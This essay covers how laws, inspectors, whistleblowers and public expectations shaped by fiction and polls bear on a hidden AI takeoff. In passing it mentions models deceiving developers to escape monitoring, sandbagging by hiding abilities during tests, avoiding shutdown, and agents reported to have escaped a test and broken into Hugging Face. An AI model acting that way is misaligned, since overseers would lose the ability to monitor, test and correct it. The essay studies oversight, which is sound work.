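California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025, covers internal deployment, meaning a company's use of an AI system for its own work, before or without releasing it. The largest developers must explain publicly how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident,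 which can include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring.

The California law defines a catastrophe by its damage, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, so faster research does not count as one. A company that considered its systems safe could therefore send the state an accurate summary every quarter without mentioning that its rate of progress had doubled.

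New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does not take effect until January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties mostly apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The Act exempts research and development before that point, and its preamble suggests that the duties do not cover a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. Lawyers could dispute whether an AI company's AI research is essential to its products.

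Chan and colleagues reviewed these three sets of rules in September and concluded that current reporting requirements either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify which indicators they must report. Voluntary reports provide some of the missing information. Anthropic, for example, has disclosed that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. But Chan and colleagues find such reporting incomplete and uneven, and a company can stop publishing the figures when they become unfavourable.

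They want governments to consider requiring standard reports on the pace of progress, the extent of automation, and how companies oversee the systems doing the work. The rules would be strictest for the companies whose systems are best at AI research. In Gwern's story, reporting depends instead on computing power, and the researcher doesn't have to report his run because it uses too little. A rule based on ability would cover a small run that produced a very capable system, but only if somebody had measured what the system could do.

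### Whom an employee may tell

California's law also bars developers from punishing employees who warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's safety rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings.

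These protections are a poor fit for the whistleblower in the forum post. They apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may not be covered. They cover reports to officials, not announcements on social media. An employee who sees research running at four times its old speed may also have no specific danger or violation to report, since improving models quickly is not illegal.

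Other laws might help. California protects employees in general when they report violations of the law, and the EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to reports of breaches of the Act. US federal law protects people who tell the Securities and Exchange Commission about suspected securities violations. At a company that sells shares, this may be the most practical route for an employee who knows that the company misled its investors about the pace of its research.

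Legal protection for whistleblowers would have done little for Gregory, David or Caleb, who keep quiet for reasons of their own. It is meant for people like the safety researchers in *AI 2027*, who know something important, have done nothing wrong, and have nobody outside the company whom they are clearly entitled to tell.

### Inspectors with a desk

A government could also send in its own people instead of depending on whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider placing outside experts inside certain companies, or requiring such experts to evaluate AI systems before a company deploys them internally. They cite the American agencies that supervise nuclear power stations and national banks. They also warn that a government could abuse its powers over AI research, for example by slowing down every company except one it favoured.

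The companies have endorsed a voluntary version. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading laboratories to embed outside evaluators and named METR as a suitable one. Chan and Huamani report that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported giving evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's first filing to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would slow its research only if the whole industry did.

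Gibson's Turing Registry has sweeping powers of arrest but nobody inside the company. An evaluator like METR does have inside access, and could have seen a machine like Wintermute growing. But it works at the company's invitation, can publish only what the company allows, and has no power to intervene.

Congress can demand documents. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence. A committee would know roughly what to ask for, because METR's table lists the evidence that Anthropic removed.

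## How the stories affect public expectations

Congress is more likely to demand such evidence if voters and politicians believe an intelligence explosion could begin without their noticing. Fiction might encourage that belief. There is good evidence that people encounter AI in fiction, but the evidence that fiction changes their beliefs about AI is weak and mixed, and there is almost no evidence that it makes them expect a sudden, hidden takeoff.

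### Who has seen the films

In a 2016 CBS News poll, about 81 per cent of respondents had seen at least one of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites this poll and a Blumberg survey in which 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. The Blumberg figure is harder to interpret because it includes people who had only read about AI on social media.

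Both surveys are older than ChatGPT. In autumn 2025, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) polled 2,000 American adults, whose main sources of information about AI included social media, traditional news and science communicators. Forty-six per cent used AI tools at least weekly, and fiction may matter less now that people can try AI themselves. But the poll may miss some of fiction's influence, because few people would list *The Terminator* as a source of information even if it had shaped their whole idea of AI.

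The films in the CBS poll also have little to do with hidden takeoffs. Anyone who learned about AI from *The Terminator* would expect open war. None of these surveys measured how many people know stories like *Colossus* or *Avogadro Corp*.

In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six of the 14 named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because the question contained most of its title.

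Cave and colleagues also showed people eight predictions about AI, four hopeful and four frightening. The table gives the results for the four fears.

| Fear | Had heard of it | Were concerned | Thought it likely | Thought it unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
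| People prefer AI's company to each other's | 20% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% | 30% |

The two fears people had heard of most often were also the two they found most likely. Perhaps familiar stories come to seem realistic, as Bostrom's idea of good-story bias would predict, but people may also talk more about dangers that already seem plausible. The survey can't separate the influence of fiction from that of news, because it asked what people had heard "in the media or in conversation". The prediction about powerful computers also doesn't mention how fast they would become powerful or whether anyone would notice.

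*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) analysed New York Times coverage of AI from 1986 to 2016. The share of AI articles that raised worries about losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of that period. But the newspaper's coverage linked AI to science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, when that worry was still rare. The timing suggests that something other than fiction drove the increase, such as real progress in the field. The evidence is thin, though, because paid readers found only 231 mentions of the worry in thirty years of articles. Fast and Horvitz also explained "loss of control" to their readers with two film examples, Skynet and *Ex Machina*.

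### Why fans' opinions prove little

Several surveys have compared heavy and light viewers of science fiction, with mixed results. Brewer, Bingaman and Paintsil (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. In a small early study, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, people who had seen more films about robots felt more positive about robots. But in a survey about autonomous weapons, the heaviest viewers of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons than other people were.

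The surveys may disagree because their questions differed, since a person can like household robots and still fear armed ones. But even if all the surveys agreed, they wouldn't show that films change people's minds, because people already interested in AI are more likely to choose films about it.

Suppose that 100 technology enthusiasts and 100 other people answer a poll, and that 60 per cent of the enthusiasts but 20 per cent of the others expect superintelligence soon. Eighty of the enthusiasts watch AI films, compared with 20 of the others. If the films have no effect on expectations, 52 of the 100 viewers will expect superintelligence soon, compared with 28 of the 100 non-viewers. The gap of 24 percentage points arises entirely because enthusiasts are more likely to choose to watch.

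Researchers can adjust for age, education and interest in technology only if they have measured them. Deciding at random who sees what is more reliable.

### Experiments with reminders, pictures and headlines

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment in 2018 in which they asked 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen from a list, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. As they explain on Good Authority, a political science site, half the respondents got the film questions first, which reminded them of killer robots just before they gave their opinions. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

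Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. Respondents who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and even more so if they answered the film questions first. Because the order of the questions was random, the reminder probably caused that extra opposition. This doesn't show that films caused the fans' original opinions. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction.

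An experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect. With 500 people in each half, answers to a yes-or-no question would have to differ by about six percentage points before researchers could confidently rule out chance.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports a March 2020 study of 1,936 American adults. Everyone received a definition of AI, sometimes with a sentence about its promise, its dangers or both. Some people also saw pictures of either virtual assistants, friendly robots or film villains (a Terminator with the Skynet logo, and Ultron from the *Avengers* series). Everyone then answered questions that measured their support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4.

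The film villains had no clear effect by themselves, but they did when combined with text. Support for AI was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains and read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". It was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the virtual assistants and read that AI could solve many of the world's problems. Bingaman and colleagues call the combined effect small. They measured support for AI, not beliefs about how a takeoff would happen. If the result applies more widely, a film might influence opinion most when a politician or journalist uses it to illustrate an argument.

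The largest of these experiments used news instead of fiction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three studies with 10,800 people in total in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

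The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. On a five-point scale, the rise was 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple hypotheses. A few headlines can therefore shift people's beliefs slightly, at least for a few minutes. A two-hour film might have a larger effect because people become absorbed in it, or a smaller one because they know it is fiction.

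Psychologists have also tested the effect of watching a complete film with a humanoid robot in a main role. Afterward, its viewers had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are than people who watched a different film. This fits the view that stories help people make sense of unfamiliar technology, but it doesn't show that the viewers learned anything true about the robots.

All these experiments measure only the effect of one more reminder, a weakness that better sampling can't remove. By the time a researcher shows somebody a picture of a Terminator, that person has probably known about killer robots for years, and so have most people in the control group. If decades of films had already frightened everyone equally, another reminder might have no effect, and researchers could wrongly conclude that films don't matter.

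### How soon, and how suddenly

Polls can at least show whether the public expects the kind of takeoff that fiction describes. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a Bryson Gillette poll in which 49 per cent of respondents expected expert-level AI within two years and 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five. The poll defined "expert-level" AI as systems that work independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Its "superhuman" AI is much the same as superintelligence.

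These answers put the two milestones about three years apart, which would be a slow takeoff. Before respondents answered questions about superhuman AI, they read that many researchers think the transition from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks. Bryson Gillette nevertheless reports that few respondents, apparently about a third, expected a quick transition. Of the people who knew most about present AI, 42 per cent thought a quick transition was very likely, compared with 20 per cent of those who knew least.

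Most Americans, then, do not expect the transition to happen as quickly as it does in Gwern's story or on Sable's first night, despite decades of films in which machines become self-aware and take over. The third who do expect a quick transition might have got the idea from fiction, the news or the description they had just read.

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly repeated doubling adds up, may also make fast takeoffs hard to believe in. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) discuss it as one of the reasons warnings about extinction fail to engage people. If an AI's ability doubled every four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years. Somebody who saw the first doubling and imagined the same increase every four months would expect it to grow only tenfold. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority of Americans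 said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which would be surprising if films had taught them to expect an intelligence explosion.

The polls cover concealment much less. Just under half of Bryson Gillette's respondents correctly judged whether AI can already deceive humans, and fewer knew whether it can act to avoid being shut down. Viewers of *Ex Machina* have watched a machine do both, but they may regard that as a story about the distant future. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents considered "systems improving without human permission" a good reason not to develop expert-level AI. This was the lowest share for any of the six risks listed, though only by a few points.

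People are more doubtful about the companies and governments in charge of AI. In a Pew survey that the Future of Life Institute cites, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. About half of Bryson Gillette's respondents expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards, and one in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. In a CBS News poll, most respondents doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI.

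None of these polls covers whether people think a company would know about a takeoff in its own laboratory or tell the truth about it. The closest evidence comes from Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), in which 1,087 American adults answered questions about AI aloud and in their own words. A few of them volunteered that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. They could have got that impression from *Avogadro Corp*, or from AI companies' chief executives, who have said much the same in public.

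Recent changes in opinion are also too quick for old films to explain. According to Gallup (2026), Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, although films such as *The Terminator* were equally available throughout.

### The experiment nobody in this group has run

None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of stories about hidden takeoffs. A researcher could do so by giving people one of four stories at random: one in which an AI outgrows its developers unseen, one in which an equally powerful AI announces itself, one about AI without a takeoff, and one without AI. Everyone would then answer the same questions about how long a takeoff would take, whether developers would notice, and whether they would tell anyone. If only the first story made people doubt that developers would notice, the concealment in the plot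 would be the likely cause. The researcher should ask again some months later, since an effect that fades in a week can't do much to shape public expectations.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a similar experiment on cuts to science funding. Participants worked with an AI to write a personalised story in which they had to wait 14 months for a specialist appointment because the government had reduced training grants. One comparison group read a story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. Another wrote with the AI about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity, to separate the effect of the subject from the effect of writing a story with an AI. An experiment on takeoff stories would need the same kind of control, because an exciting story on any subject might make people more anxious.

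Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose going further and simulating future technologies for people to experience. They admit that such experiments face serious threats to their validity, and think this is why scientists have been reluctant to try them. The role-plays that Avin recommends would suit this method, because researchers could observe how people respond to an ambiguous warning instead of asking them in a questionnaire to predict what they would do.

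### Leaders and what they watched

A story could affect policy more through one viewer in the White House than through millions elsewhere. People often cite three anecdotes about American leaders as evidence that fiction changes policy.

The oldest anecdote is about Ronald Reagan and *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. As the story usually goes, Reagan saw the film soon after its release and asked his top general whether such a break-in was possible. The general reported that the problem was worse than Reagan thought, and a directive on computer security followed in 1984. If the story is accurate, the film prompted a good question, since hackers could break into computers, and officials supplied the evidence. But the danger in *WarGames* is weak security, which the government could act on without believing in a hidden takeoff.

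Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2023) carried that day, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, recalled watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with him at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

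Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried before he saw the film. According to The Independent, Biden also met his science advisory council twice to discuss AI, raised the subject at two cabinet meetings, and questioned industry leaders and advocates about what the technology could do. Two days after the Associated Press story, another article in Fortune (2023) said that the film "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which went further than Reed had. The order required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, a measure that owes more to those briefings than to the film.

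*AI 2027* was written to influence people like JD Vance, the vice president. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about it. *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025) opens with questions including "When will Skynet be fully operational?" That month Vance told Douthat in another interview that he was worried about such things and had read the paper by "the guy that you had on". In *AI #117*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as a reason for others to write, since someone like Vance might read the result.

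Vance's remark is good evidence that *AI 2027* reached him, but it doesn't show that reading it changed any decision. It is also unclear what he would have learned from it. Because OpenBrain is racing a Chinese company, some readers have taken the scenario mainly as a warning about China. Politicians could finish it determined either to slow down or to win the race.

To show that a story changed a policy, a historian would need evidence such as policy drafts from before and after a leader encountered the story, or staff testimony that nobody had considered the option until then. Carpenter, in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, took this more laborious approach to the campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons. She interviewed leading campaigners and observed their main events, because researchers often assert a link between popular culture and policy but rarely check it against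 what people in politics do.

### Distraction or preparation

Critics of AI fiction worry mainly about the cumulative effect of decades of films on what people look for. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories came from science fiction authors' imagination rather than the state of the technology. One interviewee said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to discuss, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. These are experts' opinions about the public, though the quarter of British respondents who described AI as robots give them some support.

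The complaint about sudden awakenings is the most relevant to hidden takeoffs. People who expect an AI to become conscious and announce itself may ignore a company whose research has doubled in speed. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that some also used consciousness or self-awareness to define a dangerous machine. But the better stories about hidden takeoffs, such as *Avogadro Corp* and *AI 2027*, don't depend on consciousness.

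Bareis and colleagues also make the political objection that takeover scenarios fit for a blockbuster are increasingly shaping policy, while researchers neglect present harms and the power of large technology companies. Their examples include a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction, and a Californian bill on AI safety that did not become law. But the warning came from a statement signed by scientists and company leaders, and an organisation concerned with AI safety had helped to draft the bill. These examples show that arguments about extinction have reached governments, but not that fiction was the reason.

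An article in The Wire Science suggests that the people who build AI and profit from it are keen to discuss its existential risks partly because calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harm their products already do. This is a fair reason to distrust their motives, but a company can profit from a warning that is also true. The article also says that there is no obvious path from present models to an AI that could get around every effort to contain it. That claim has become harder to believe since OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

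Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether reading about AI catastrophe distracts people from AI's other harms. People who read about catastrophe did not consistently become less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses, and every group remained more worried about those harms than about extinction. The public can evidently worry about both. A parliamentary committee with limited time may still have to choose which to address, but the experiments did not study that.

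Defenders of such stories see vividness as an advantage. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people are more willing to read it to the end. He adds that it can help people who already share its concerns decide what to work on. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* makes a similar case for *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky's objection to detail also applies here, so a writer who uses vividness to persuade has to get the forecast right by other means.

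The stronger defence is that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. *Big bang, low bar*, as its title suggests, makes this argument in reply to a Nature editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. On this view, critics would have to show that a hidden takeoff is extremely improbable, not just that it sounds like a film. Recent evidence about how companies measure their own progress makes that harder to show.

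Both sides may overestimate how much these stories influence the public. Trippenbach and colleagues report that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises more when people hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. If direct warnings of extinction have no lasting effect, a novel about a misbehaving email assistant is unlikely to panic people or prepare them.

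### Which mistake would be worse?

People might expect an intelligence explosion to be much easier or much harder to notice than it would be.

People who expect an unmistakable takeoff will wait for a dramatic event before they demand action. They may also support rules that check for danger at the wrong stage. In the 2025 poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans wanted slow, heavily regulated development of AI, and about as many favoured rules like those for medicines, with extensive testing before deployment. Such tests would examine products before release, so most of a takeoff could happen before the first test unless the rules also covered systems that developers use internally.

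Expecting an invisible takeoff also causes problems. If an AI might always be sandbagging, or hiding its abilities during tests, no test result can reassure anyone, and a company that tests honestly gains nothing by publishing its results. A government could also claim sweeping powers to fight a danger that it says leaves no evidence. Other people might give up on influencing AI. In 2019, 62 per cent of Cave and colleagues' respondents already felt unable to influence how AI develops, and some said the technology would advance whatever anyone did.

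If a missed takeoff could be irreversible, even a small chance of one can justify paying for inspections. Suppose that inspecting the leading companies costs one unit a year, that a missed takeoff would do 1,000 units of damage, and that inspections halve the chance of missing one. Inspections are then worth the money if the chance of a missed takeoff without them is above 0.2 per cent a year. These numbers are invented. Real inspections might reduce the chance by far less than half, but the damage could also be far more than 1,000 times the cost of inspections.

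People can more easily correct the mistaken belief that a takeoff would be hard to see than the mistaken belief that it would be obvious. Those who expect it to be hard to see have a reason to pay for inspectors, who will find that the signs are plain. People have no reason to send inspectors if they think a takeoff would be obvious, so they may learn of their mistake only from the takeoff itself. But if the stories convince people that looking is useless, they won't send inspectors either, and the first belief will be no easier to correct than the second.
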